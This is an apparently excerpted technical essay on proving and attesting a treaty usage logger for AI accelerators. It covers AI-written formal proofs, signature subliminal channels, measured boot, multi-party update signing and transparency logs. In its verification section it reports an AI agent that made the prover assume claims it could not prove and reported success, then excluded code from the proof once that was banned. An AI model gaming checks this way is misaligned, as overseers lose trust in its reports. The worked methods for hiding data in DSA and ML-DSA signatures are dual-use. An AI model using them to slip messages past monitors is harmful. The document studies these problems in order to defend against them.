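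In 2024 the Parfait team verified a data-signing device built on Ibex, the processor core used in OpenTitan. The device has 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of Verilog. The proof shows that the signals on its wires, including their timing, reveal no more than a 40-line specification permits. A usage logger would do similar work, but would add a counter and a clock.

Nvidia began trying SPARK, a language that supports formal methods, in 2018 and now uses it for parts of its GPUs' boot code and for checks on the firmware image. By 2022 it had more than 50 developers trained in SPARK, according to AdaCore, which sells the tools. This suggests that a leading chip vendor could verify a logger with its own staff. But the GPU firmware is proprietary, so rival governments can't rerun the proofs.

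### The fall in cost during 2026

Until recently, the main objection to formal verification was its cost. AI has changed this by writing most of the proof. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company.

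The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it fails. The team turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that the programs meet them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed internal check. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

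Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a figure of about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At that rate, a logger of 5,000 instructions would need a proof of about 170,000 lines, though nobody would have to read it.

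A proof that firmware never crashes would not make a usage log believable, because a program can halve every reading without crashing. The same project also produced a result closer to what a logger needs, a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library follows its published standard.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports proofs about the unmodified machine code of Signal's messaging library. The proofs cover secrecy and authentication, including the protection of old messages if an attacker later steals a key. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people still have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that the proofs rely on.

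Smaller projects give a better idea of the human effort involved. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used AI agents to write and verify security software in SPARK. Three components took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in computing charges. Philipp estimates that doing this by hand would have taken 20 to 40 times as much human work, but the estimate rests on one comparison. For most components, the agents proved only that no run-time errors occur. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a researcher working with Claude finished 39,000 lines of proof about a programming language in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

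At these prices, each government could commission its own proof of the logger instead of relying on the vendor's, though agreeing on the specification would cost more than the proof itself.

Many of the new proofs are about binaries, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as one reason for working on machine code and reports a proof that covers an entire Linux process. If a sabotaged compiler added an instruction that halved every reading, the binary would violate the accuracy property, and no valid proof of that property could exist. A researcher at zkSecurity goes further and has AI agents write RISC-V assembly directly, with Lean proofs and no C or Rust. This might suit a program as short as the logger, but governments would still want a matching build from readable source so that their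 reviewers could understand what they had approved.

### When the specification is wrong

A logger that never writes an entry satisfies four of the five properties. It logs no false values, puts no entries out of order, leaks no secrets and never disturbs the accelerator. Only the fifth, completeness, rules it out. If negotiators dropped that property, or weakened it by mistake, a vendor could supply a useless logger and still prove that it met the specification.

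This happens in real verified software. One of Philipp's agents wrote code for SSH, a protocol for secure connections, and swapped two fields in the formula for its encryption keys. The code passed every proof because the specification didn't state the right order. The mistake was found when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In another component, the agent wrote an encoder that was correct only for the smallest of several key sizes. Tests against published values for the larger sizes revealed the error.

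A specification can also contain an error. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that the specification behind libcrux, a verified cryptographic library, used the wrong rounding constant in one function. The company was in a public dispute with the library's makers, but the specification is public, so anyone can compare the constant with the standard.

Ordinary tests are therefore still useful after a proof. Inspectors could run known workloads on an accelerator and compare the log with totals they calculated independently. They could also plant faults in the firmware, such as the `<=` loop or a halved reading, and try the proof again. If the proof still succeeded, the specification would be missing a requirement that rules out the fault.

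### When the machine differs from its model

The proof about entry numbers treated Save as a single event. Real memory may write a number one byte at a time. Stored in two bytes, lowest first, 255 is (255, 0) and 256 is (0, 1). If the power fails after the first byte changes, the memory contains (0, 0), and the entry number has fallen from 255 to zero. With one entry a minute, a host would get a chance to lower the number this way about every four hours. The logger can avoid the problem by writing the new entry to a second location and then changing a single bit to select it. But the need for this repair will appear in the proof only if the model includes power failures halfway through a write.

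The model also has to specify which circuits can change the usage counter. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, tested part of NVDLA, an accelerator design that Nvidia has published. The component that receives configuration commands couldn't identify their sender, and in simulation it forwarded 30 of 31 test commands to other circuits without checking permission. This isn't necessarily a vulnerability, because a complete chip might block unauthorized commands before they reach that component. But if a proof about the logger assumes that only the accelerator's arithmetic units can change the counter, and another processor can reach it by a similar route, the logger could undercount usage despite the proof.

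Parfait shows how to reduce this risk by proving properties of the firmware and the circuit design together. These proofs do not show that the manufactured silicon matches the design, and Baker and colleagues list automatically comparing the two as an open research problem.

Most models leave out physical attacks. In 2021 Adam Zabrocki and Alex Matrosov described an attack on RISC-V boot code that Nvidia had written in SPARK. The RISC-V manual did not define the initial value of the register that tells the processor where to jump when an instruction fails. An attacker who disturbed the chip's operation before the firmware set that register could divert the processor to other code. This could work even if all the firmware's proofs were correct, because they assumed that the processor executed every instruction properly.

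Most proofs also ignore timing. The confidentiality property fixes the content of each entry, but a dishonest logger could delay some entries by a millisecond to send a hidden message. Philipp used testing tools to look for timing leaks and doesn't count the results as proof. The proofs in Knox and Parfait cover every clock cycle, but not a chip's power use or radio emissions.

### Bugs in verified systems

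Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that even seL4 and CompCert have had bugs, and wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" without naming the properties they proved. A treaty should follow this rule and list the proved properties and the assumptions with every claim about the logger.

Two studies found bugs in verified software only outside the code that had been proved correct. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested 11 C compilers with random programs and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler had errors, but CompCert's were in parts that its proof didn't cover, and about six processor-years of testing revealed no wrong output from its verified core. A 2017 study of three verified distributed systems found 16 bugs, all of them in specifications, verification tools or the connections to unverified software.

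*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more recent case of the same pattern. Fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that runs beneath the program. A logger should have as little supporting code as possible, and its proof should cover whatever remains. Inspectors could then concentrate on a short list of assumptions, where a hostile vendor would have the best chance of hiding a fault.

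### Who reviews a specification that AI helped write

AI agents sometimes pass a check by weakening it. Philipp's agent couldn't prove some of its claims about a cryptographic component, so it made the prover assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded sections of code from the proof instead. A dishonest vendor might do the same on purpose and blame the model. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* warns that when an agent writes both the specifications and the proofs, the verifier's acceptance doesn't establish that the agent "preserved the intended claim or trust base".

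 In that 2026 paper's own system, people supply the top-level requirements and the agent writes only the internal ones.

A treaty could divide the work in a similar way. The delegations would approve the five properties, the processor model and the list of assumptions, sign a hash of those files, and let AI write everything else. Philipp's verification system likewise freezes each specification after review and blocks the agents from editing it. It also compares the assumptions in the code with a published list and reports any difference. These checks ran under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent could have disabled them. Governments should run such checks on separate machines.

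People still have to decide whether the formulas express what the treaty means. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modeling become the bottleneck. The logger's small size helps with this too, because specialists from each country could read a few pages of formulas line by line. That would be much harder with the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs.

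AI can help inspectors look for omissions in the formulas. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find violations of a program's unwritten rules, and the simplest worked best. Each delegation could use its own models to look for ways to cheat while still satisfying every formula.

The delegations could also translate the treaty's wording into logic separately, then try to prove that their versions are equivalent. Suppose the American version requires an entry before the accelerator does any work, while the Chinese version allows the first entry at any time in the first hour of work. The attempt would fail and could produce a counterexample: a chip that works for 59 minutes, loses power and leaves no entry. Officials who can't read either formula could still decide whether the treaty should allow that.

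## Stopping log entries from carrying hidden messages

A proof of the "declared inputs only" property covers the approved firmware, but the host can't be certain that its chips run that firmware, so it will also want to check each log entry before it leaves the building. The host can read the entry's serial number, time and usage reading, but it must not be able to produce the signature, or it could forge its own log. The signature is about 64 bytes that look random, and the host has to give one to a foreign government with every entry. It therefore needs some assurance that nobody has hidden a message in those bytes.

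### Counting missiles without locating them

In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. Trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, so that a surprise attack would have to destroy every silo. A sealed unit in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile", and a Soviet-built cryptographic module inside the unit would authenticate the report. The Soviets could count the "missile" reports without knowing which silos they came from.

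Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, realized that the authentication code could carry information beyond what the Americans had agreed to send. Ten extra bits would be enough to identify one silo in 1,000. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the earliest methods could hide only a couple of bits, but by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred.

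The story comes mostly from Simmons, and some details are uncertain. Schmeh (2018), in *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol*, could not reconstruct the original trick from Simmons's account. One of Schmeh's readers suspects that the missile was the MX. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly agreed that the method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never built the system, because of its cost.

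Simmons later illustrated the problem with two prisoners who plan an escape by letter. The warden reads every letter and delivers only harmless ones. The prisoners add an authentication code to each letter so they can detect forged letters, and they hide their plans in the code. With a usage log, the host is the warden, and the prisoners are the firmware and whoever receives its hidden messages.

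In the first version, hiding l bits in an r-bit code left only r − l bits to protect against forgery. If the prisoners hid 10 bits in a 30-bit code, a forger's chance of guessing a valid code would rise from about one in a billion to about one in a million. Simmons called the channel "subliminal" because it operates in plain view but can be as hard to detect as the cipher is to break.

### How a random number becomes a message

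Many signature schemes require the signer to pick a new random number k for each message. In the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), whose elliptic-curve version is still widely used, a signature on a message with hash h consists of two numbers:

r = (gᵏ mod p) mod q

s = k⁻¹(h + xr) mod q

Here x is the private key, p, q and g are public, "mod" means the remainder after division, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k, mod q. With p = 23, q = 11, g = 4, x = 7 and h = 5, the signature is (5, 9) if the signer picks k = 2 and (9, 3) if it picks k = 8. Both are valid signatures on the same entry, so a dishonest signer could use one to mean "no" and the other to mean "yes".

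With numbers of realistic size, the firmware can try one k after another until the last 20 bits of r match the data to be sent. This takes about a million tries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), each needing only one multiplication because gᵏ⁺¹ is g times gᵏ. At one entry a minute, 20 bits per signature comes to 28,800 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes, per chip per day. If the firmware encrypts the data first, the signatures look random to the host, as ordinary ones do.

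A receiver who has the private key can recover all of k, since

k = s⁻¹(h + xr) mod q

For the signature (9, 3), s⁻¹ is 4 and h + xr is 68, which leaves 2 after division by 11, so k = 4 × 2 = 8. The firmware can then use k as the message without searching. In a 256-bit scheme, that gives nearly 32 bytes per entry, or about 46 kilobytes a day.

The receiver could get the signing key x from a vendor that kept a copy at the factory. Alternatively, the firmware could sign a single entry with a nonce k that the receiver already knows, which would let the receiver compute x = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod q. With the key, the receiver could also forge entries that made an honest host look guilty.

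### Removing the signer's choice

The simplest defense is a signature scheme in which each message has only one valid signature. RSA can work this way if the rules fix how to prepare the message. With the toy public key N = 33 and e = 3, the signature on the prepared message h = 5 must be a number below 33 whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, and only 14 fits. BLS, a newer elliptic-curve scheme, also gives one signature per message. The host must check that the public key is properly formed, since a dishonest vendor could choose an RSA key that allows several valid signatures for the same message.

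Deterministic signing protects the host much less, although it looks similar. The signer calculates k from the private key and the message, so an honest signer always produces the same signature for a given message. But a signature made with a different k also passes verification, and only someone with the private key can check whether the signer followed the rule. EdDSA, a popular deterministic scheme, has this weakness. *A Subliminal Channel in EdDSA* demonstrates a high-capacity channel in the scheme and concludes that no existing countermeasure is sufficient for network protocols that rely on EdDSA.

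If the chip changed its key every month, the host could check deterministic signatures afterwards. Once the inspector had the month's complete log, the chip would give the old private key to the host, which could recompute every signature. By then, forging entries for that month would be pointless. But this check would reveal a leak only after it had happened, and the firmware would need a function for exporting keys, which an attacker would want to misuse.

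Alternatively, both sides could contribute to the random number. For the random fields in network traffic, Cankaya and colleagues propose a coin-flip protocol in which each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and a device combines them. In DSA, the chip can't reveal the random number k, because the host could then calculate the private key. The two sides could instead do the following.

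1. The host picks a random number b and sends the chip a hash of it.
2. The chip calculates a number a from its key, the entry and that hash, and shows the host A = gᵃ mod p.
3. The host reveals b. The chip checks it against the hash and signs with k = a + b mod q.
4. The host checks that r = (A × gᵇ mod p) mod q.

If a = 6 and b = 2, then A = 2 and gᵇ = 16. Their product, 32, leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, which matches r in the signature (9, 3). The host has now confirmed, without learning k, that the chip used b. The hash in the first step protects the inspector, because without it the host could cut the power, repeat the exchange with the same a and a different b, and usually solve the two resulting equations for the private key.

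The chip can still hide a message by aborting whenever the result doesn't contain the bits it is programmed to send. To set one bit this way, it would have to abort about half the time. To set 20 bits, it would have to abort about a million times per entry, which any host would notice.

*Deterministic Signatures, Subliminal channels and Hardware wallets* (2014) describes a similar problem between manufacturers and owners of hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to digital money. A treaty logger could therefore borrow designs from the wallet industry, which already has to protect users from their own signing devices.

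### The rest of the entry

Even with a perfect signature scheme, the firmware could hide data in the usage reading. A chip at full speed does 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a minute, so if the firmware replaced the last 40 bits of the reading with stolen data, the error would be less than 0.005 percent of a minute's work. The hidden message would be twice as long as the 20 bits in the signature.

Rounding removes most of this space. The specification could have the logger drop the last 50 bits of each reading, so that it reports usage in units of 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) operations. A chip at full speed then adds 21 or 22 units a minute. Even firmware that ignored the real usage could convey only about 4.5 bits per entry, and less if the host compared the readings with its own records. The inspector loses almost no accuracy, because the readings are running totals. Rounding errors therefore don't accumulate,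 and the total for any period is off by less than three seconds of work.

Log entries should record the time in whole minutes, which is precise enough, because the last digits of a nanosecond timestamp could hide a message. The host can calculate the serial number, boot number and previous hash for itself, so these fields leave no room for a message as long as their length and format are fixed.

A logger that could choose the millisecond within a minute at which to send an entry would have 60,000 options, so its timing could convey nearly 16 bits per entry. *A Survey of Covert Channels and Countermeasures in Computer Network Protocols* (2007) covers two decades of such methods, which use timing and packet formats. The host can block them by storing the entries, sorting them by serial number, and sending them once a month in a file that its own computer writes. Cankaya and colleagues' design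 gives the monitored party similar control over when the device's hashes are sent, and optical splitters let each side see what goes out.

Controlling the release also lets the host discard most of the signatures. Because the entries are linked in a hash chain, a signature on the latest entry authenticates every earlier entry, so a host that hands over a month's log can delete all the signatures except the last. This reduces the amount of information the signatures can leak by a factor of more than 40,000, with no loss of assurance for the inspector.

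An inspector checking that an answer is fresh will want it in less than a month. The host can release these answers after a shorter, fixed delay and limit how many the inspector may request. The random number that the inspector includes in a request could also be a secret command to the firmware. To prevent this, the host can combine it with a random number of its own, give the chip only a hash of the two, and tell the inspector its own number afterwards.

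These measures will not stop all leakage. A dishonest logger could fake a failure at a chosen minute of the day, which would convey about 10 bits. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that faked hardware failures could convey about one kilobit a day from a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and they think trying to block every bit is probably futile.

### The post-quantum problem

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, BLS and DSA, and governments now have more reason to replace them quickly. On December 2, 2026, American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had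 separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Inquisitr, *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses*, 2026).

The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, the main American standard for quantum-resistant signatures. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) describes a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA, but the standard itself remains secure. The host's concern is that ML-DSA leaves a lot of room for hidden data.

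To sign, the chip picks a long list of random numbers y and publishes

z = y + c·s₁

where s₁ is part of the private key and c comes from a hash that covers the message. The random numbers hide the key. But a receiver who knows s₁ can subtract c·s₁ and read y. If c·s₁ were 6 and the firmware wanted to send 41, z would be 47.

Galteland and Gjøsteen (2019), in *Subliminal channels in post-quantum digital signature schemes*, looked for subliminal channels in the candidates for the new signature standards. Idrassi (2026), in *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding*, worked out the details of such a channel for the final standard and built it into an existing C library. Unmodified verification software accepts the resulting signatures. The signature sizes below come from *Performance Analysis of Quantum-Secure Digital Signature Algorithms in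 Blockchain* (2026).

| Version | Signature (bytes) | Hidden capacity (bytes) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 2,272 | 94% |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 3,168 | 96% |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 4,448 | 96% |

At one signature a minute, ML-DSA-65 could convey 4.6 megabytes per chip per day, about 100 times as much as a 256-bit DSA signature.

The defenses also work less well for ML-DSA. The chip can't show the host its random numbers, because even one leaked bit of them per signature lets an attacker recover the key, as Schubert, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Descent into Broken Trust*. The four-step check for DSA doesn't carry over either, because the value the chip would have to show the host exposes part of the private key. ML-DSA also requires the signer to discard unsuitable attempts and start again, so dishonest firmware can keep retrying until a signature carries its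 hidden message and pass off the extra attempts as required ones.

ML-DSA has a deterministic mode, but the IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) says there is "no reason to prefer" it and calls fresh randomness essential where attackers can disturb the chip. A draft from the IRTF, an internet research body, cites attacks that flip bits in memory or manipulate a processor's voltage. If an attacker makes a deterministic signer repeat a signature and disturbs the chip the second time, they may be able to calculate the key from the difference between the two results. A host could easily try this because it has the chip and can keep cutting the power until the logger signs a saved entry again. The standard advice therefore protects the inspector but leaves the host exposed to hidden messages. One compromise would be to replace the random input with a protected count of signing attempts.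 The chip would then never repeat a calculation, and its output would still depend only on declared inputs.

Threshold signing, in which several devices each hold a share of the key, might let the host take part in every signature without being able to sign alone. *TALUS* (2026) describes a way to do this that produces standard ML-DSA signatures. In a test with two million samples, four ways of biasing a participant's random numbers revealed no measurable extra information about the key. But the test did not examine whether a participant could hide messages, and the full security proof against participants who break the rules is still to come.

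Hash-based signatures may suit a logger better. The signer publishes one hash that commits it to a large set of secret values, and each signature reveals the values that correspond to one message. Finding other values that pass the check would require breaking the hash function. The standard versions include a random number chosen by the signer, but a treaty could replace it with a fixed rule that anyone can check. Each key can sign only a limited number of times, but a chip that signs once a day needs only about 3,650 signatures in ten years.

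The host could also send a zero-knowledge proof instead of the signature, which would convince the inspector that the host has a valid signature without revealing it. The host's own computer would generate the proof, so the chip's choice of random numbers would never reach the inspector. This would work with ML-DSA, but both sides would have more software to audit.

### What a leak could steal

How much a leak matters depends on the size of the secret. The table compares a one-terabyte AI model, stolen in pieces through 10,000 chips, with a 32-byte encryption key stolen through one chip.

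| Channel | Per chip per day | Time to steal the model | Time to steal the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-65 every minute, receiver has the signing key | 4.6 MB | 22 days | 1 minute |
| 256-bit DSA every minute, receiver has the signing key | 46 kB | 6 years | about 1 minute |
| 20 bits per signature, every minute | 3.6 kB | 76 years | 13 minutes |
| ML-DSA-65 once a day, receiver has the signing key | 3.2 kB | 86 years | 1 day |
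| 20 bits per signature, once a day | 2.5 bytes | 110,000 years | 13 days |

An ML-DSA signature every minute would be unacceptable to any host with a valuable model. Releasing only one a day makes it hopeless to steal the model through signatures, but does little to protect the encryption key, since a single ML-DSA signature is large enough to hold a hundred copies of it. A spy with the key could decrypt a copy of the model stolen years earlier. Changing keys often limits how much data each one can decrypt, though the firmware could store an old key and send it later.

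For secrets this short, the host needs either a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per log entry or a logger that has no access to the secrets. A separate processor with no connection to the accelerator's memory could still leak its own signing key and a more detailed usage history, but it would have no model or encryption keys to leak.

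## Checking which firmware runs and who may change it

The proofs, the matching builds and the limits on hidden messages all concern one approved binary. But the host keeps the chips in its own building, so the inspector needs evidence that each chip runs that binary now and will keep running it.

### How a chip measures its firmware

A chip starts in stages. The first code it runs sits in read-only memory that the manufacturer builds into the silicon. This start-up code loads the next stage, hashes it, and only then runs it. The second stage does the same for the third, and so on until the logger starts. Because each program is hashed before it runs, it cannot interfere with its own measurement.

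The hashes go into a register that firmware can add to but can't overwrite. If the register holds m and the next stage is s, the new value is

m′ = H(m, H(s))

The toy hash function from the timestamp example squares each sum and keeps the remainder after division by 9,973. With this function, three stages with the hashes 12, 345 and 678 take the register from 0 to 144, then 9,742, then 349. If somebody alters the second stage so that its hash becomes 346, the register ends at 8,957, although the logger hasn't changed. With a real hash function, the altered stage cannot practically restore the expected value, because the start-up code recorded the stage's hash before the stage ran.

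For an attestation, the inspector sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the register's value. The software that Trask and colleagues describe also creates a new key pair each time it starts and puts the public key in the signed report. A logger should likewise put the public key for its log in the signed report. Otherwise the host could use an untampered chip for the attestation while a tampered chip wrote the log.

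The inspector must also know that the report came from a real chip. Normally the vendor issues a certificate for each chip's public key, but a vendor helping the host could certify an ordinary computer programmed to report 349. Inspectors can guard against this by recording the public keys of chips they have seen in person and rejecting reports from any others.

### Calculating the reference value

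The inspector now needs a reference value to compare the measurement with. Chip companies usually supply this value, as Nvidia does through its attestation service. If the builds are reproducible, the inspector can compile every stage from source, hash the results, and repeat the chip's calculation without asking the vendor. Governments without the necessary staff can ask another party to do this.

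To do this, the inspector needs the source code of every measured stage. If the second stage is secret, the inspector has to accept the vendor's figure of 345 for it, and the result is only as trustworthy as that figure. Trask and colleagues face this problem with the closed firmware in AMD and Intel processors. The processors at least include that firmware's version in their attestations, so a user can reject anything older than a chosen release.

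*Attestable Audit* (2026) adds an audit to compiling inside an enclave, for code that a developer won't publish. A second program examines the source in the enclave and produces its own signed certificate. Both programs are public, so a verifier can calculate their measurements and confirm that nobody altered them. The inspector still has to trust the enclave's manufacturer.

### Code that reports on itself

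Measured boot has a weak point at the start, because no earlier program measures the start-up code. A tampered version of that code could load an altered second stage and still add 345 to the register, since it only needs to store that number. Every later value would then match the reference value. Baker and colleagues warn that firmware is in effect used to verify itself, and compare the problem to Thompson's compiler. They expect attestation to catch less sophisticated tampering, and suggest sampling chips and reading the memory that holds the start-up code directly from the silicon.

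The same problem returns if an update can replace an early boot stage. A new logger can't change its own measurement, but a new second stage can report a false measurement of the logger. The vendor should therefore put as little code as possible in the stages before the logger, and the parties should apply their strictest approval rules to those stages.

### Between one check and the next

A measurement describes the code that a chip started, so the host could still cheat between attestations, for example by changing the logger while it is running. Trask and colleagues describe an enclave with remote login switched on, where an administrator could alter the software after an outsider had received its signed hash. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers designed to prevent this. They answer AI requests from Apple's phones and computers, have no remote login or debugging tools, and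 can't load new code after they start. A logger is simpler than these servers, and its processor can lock the memory that holds the logger's code.

The host's other option is to restart the chip with different firmware, train a model overnight, and bring back the approved logger by morning. Besides the counter of clock cycles without properly signed firmware, Baker and colleagues list several defenses:

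- The vendor can remove the setting that turns secure boot off, which many chips have. Vendors have tried this before and left flaws that attackers could exploit.
- The inspector can send queries at random times and require quick answers.
- The inspector can give the chip a password at start-up and ask for it back later. The chip keeps it only in working memory, so a power cut erases it.
- Electricity meters can help to show whether a chip kept working.

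Enough random queries can catch even brief substitutions of the firmware. A host that ran other firmware 1 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 queries undetected. But each answer must be due before the host could restart the approved firmware, and Baker and colleagues warn that this deadline may be incompatible with keeping the chips off outside networks. The deadline also conflicts with the host's wish to hold back each answer for a fixed time so that its timing can't carry a message.

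A usage log can work without quick answers. The start-up code can derive the log's signing key from a secret in the chip and the measurement of the firmware, so that different firmware gets a different key and can't sign entries for the hours when the logger wasn't running. The start-up code should also raise the boot number at every start, whichever firmware it loads. If the log then jumped from boot 7 to boot 9, the inspector would know that the chip had started once without the logger. Under the rule for gaps, all the missing time would count as work at top speed, so the host would gain nothing by swapping the firmware.

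### Who signs an update

An update can replace the audited firmware in a few minutes. The inspector will notice at the next attestation, because the new binary will have a different measurement, but by then that binary may have leaked the host's secrets. The approval rule determines which binaries a chip will accept in the first place.

| Signatures required | Who can block an urgent fix | Who can get a change approved | What stolen keys allow |
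|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The vendor | The vendor, or a government that can compel it | One key lets a thief sign anything |
| Vendor and host | Either of them | Both together, against the inspector | A host that steals the vendor's key can sign anything |
| Vendor and inspector | Either of them | Both together, against the host | An inspector that steals the vendor's key can sign anything |
| Any k of n parties | Any n − k + 1 parties | Any k parties | A thief needs k keys, or fewer with accomplices |

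Most devices use the first rule. Both the vendor and the chip's owner sign Caliptra's firmware. This protects the owner from the vendor, but it would not reassure American inspectors if the vendor and the owner were both Chinese. Requiring the vendor and the inspector to sign instead would not reassure a Chinese owner if American inspectors examined its Nvidia chips, because both signers would be American.

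Approving a change does not force the host to install it. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to compel installation, in which the accelerator needs a new license every few months and each license specifies the oldest firmware version allowed. A logger that could stop the accelerator in this way would violate the passivity property. Petrie and Aarne also point out that voluntary updates are enough for a system that only reports on use, since the attestation reveals the version. An inspector could announce a date after which it would treat hours logged by the old version as unrecorded.

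### Three signatures out of five

Suppose the chip stores public keys for an American vendor and the US, Chinese, Brazilian and Swiss governments, and it accepts an update with valid signatures from any three of them. Reviewers then find the `<=` error that lets a host overwrite part of the usage reading. The vendor fixes it, all five parties rebuild the binary, and their hashes match. China delays, but the vendor, the United States and Switzerland sign. As in Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the chip hashes the binary, checks each signature against the stored keys, and counts each signer only once. It accepts the update at the third valid signature.

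The three-of-five rule also tolerates up to two absent parties or two stolen keys. If each party has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, at least three of the five can sign 99 percent of the time, whereas a rule requiring two parties to both sign would work only 81 percent of the time. If each key has a 5 percent chance of being stolen over ten years, the chance that thieves get the three keys they need is about 1 in 860. These figures assume that the risks are independent. If all five parties kept their keys in the same model of security device, one flaw could expose every key.

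The choice of signers matters as much as their number. Five parties can form ten groups of three, and four of those groups leave out China, but only one leaves out both the vendor and the US government. If the two American parties always voted together, they would need one more signature, while China would need two. With that third signature, they could approve firmware that China suspected of spying, then accuse China of running an outdated version if it refused the update.

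The parties could prevent this by requiring both rival governments to be among the three signers. Either government could then block an urgent fix, because any voting rule that lets a government stop a hostile update also lets it stop a useful one. For a passive logger, the veto seems the smaller risk. If China blocked the fix, inspectors could stop relying on logs from the faulty version and assume the chips ran at top speed, but nobody could retrieve a model that a hostile update had leaked.

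Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority for a new system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. They also note that an update could change the list of signers. If three signatures were enough to change the list, three parties could remove the other two and then approve whatever they liked, so changing it should require at least four signatures, including both governments'.

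### Old versions with valid signatures

After the repair, the faulty version still carries valid signatures, so the chips need rollback protection to keep a host from reinstalling it.

ArmoredWitness' *Transparency* describes one way to stop older firmware from running, used in a small open-source device that helps to check public logs. The device's firmware records the highest version that has started successfully, in memory that prevents old contents from being restored, and halts if its own version is lower. Because a version is recorded only after it starts successfully, a broken update does not lock out the previous working version.

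Rollback protection also prevents a legitimate return to an earlier version. If version 5 turned out to be worse than version 4, the parties would have to approve version 4's code again as version 6. They should limit how far the version number can rise in one update, because a malicious update numbered at the top of the range would block every later repair.

### A public list of approved binaries

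Even under a good signing rule, the required number of parties could sign a binary in secret. A transparency log can reveal that binary, provided that chips run only binaries listed in the log. The log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't otherwise change without being caught.

Suppose the list contains four binaries with hashes a, b, c and d. The operator calculates p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d) and the root r = H(p, q), then signs r. To prove that c is on the list, the operator supplies d and p. Anyone can then calculate q from c and d, calculate the root from p and q, and compare it with r. For a list of a million binaries, such a proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

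If the operator adds a fifth binary e, the new root H(r, e) is computed from the old root r, which shows that the first four binaries are still included. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) explains that the append-only property always concerns a pair of snapshots. Each government should therefore keep every root it receives, because one inconsistent pair proves that the operator removed something.

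An operator could still keep two lists, each of which passes the append-only test, and show one to American inspectors and the other to Chinese hosts. The usual defense is a group of witnesses, who sign a root only if it is consistent with the roots they signed before. Users accept a root once enough witnesses have signed it. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that 15 ArmoredWitness devices were in use, but one team, TrustFabric, was responsible for all of them. Under a treaty, each government could run its own witness.

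Witnesses check only the list's consistency and don't examine the firmware, so somebody must still rebuild each listed firmware binary and confirm that reviewers approved its source. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, warns that people often forget one of the necessary checks because they assume the log has already been verified.

### What Apple and Google publish

Apple records measurements of all the code on its Private Cloud Compute servers in a transparency log. An iPhone encrypts its request so that only servers with logged software can read it. Outsiders can download the binaries, run them in a simulated server on a Mac, and earn up to $1 million for reporting a serious flaw. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists a $100,000 reward for finding a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

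Apple publishes the source of only some components, under a license that limits its use, so outsiders can't rebuild the whole system. They also have to trust the hardware, because users can't repeat the checks on it. Apple photographs the servers' components at high resolution before sealing them, and an outside observer monitors the later checks at the data center.

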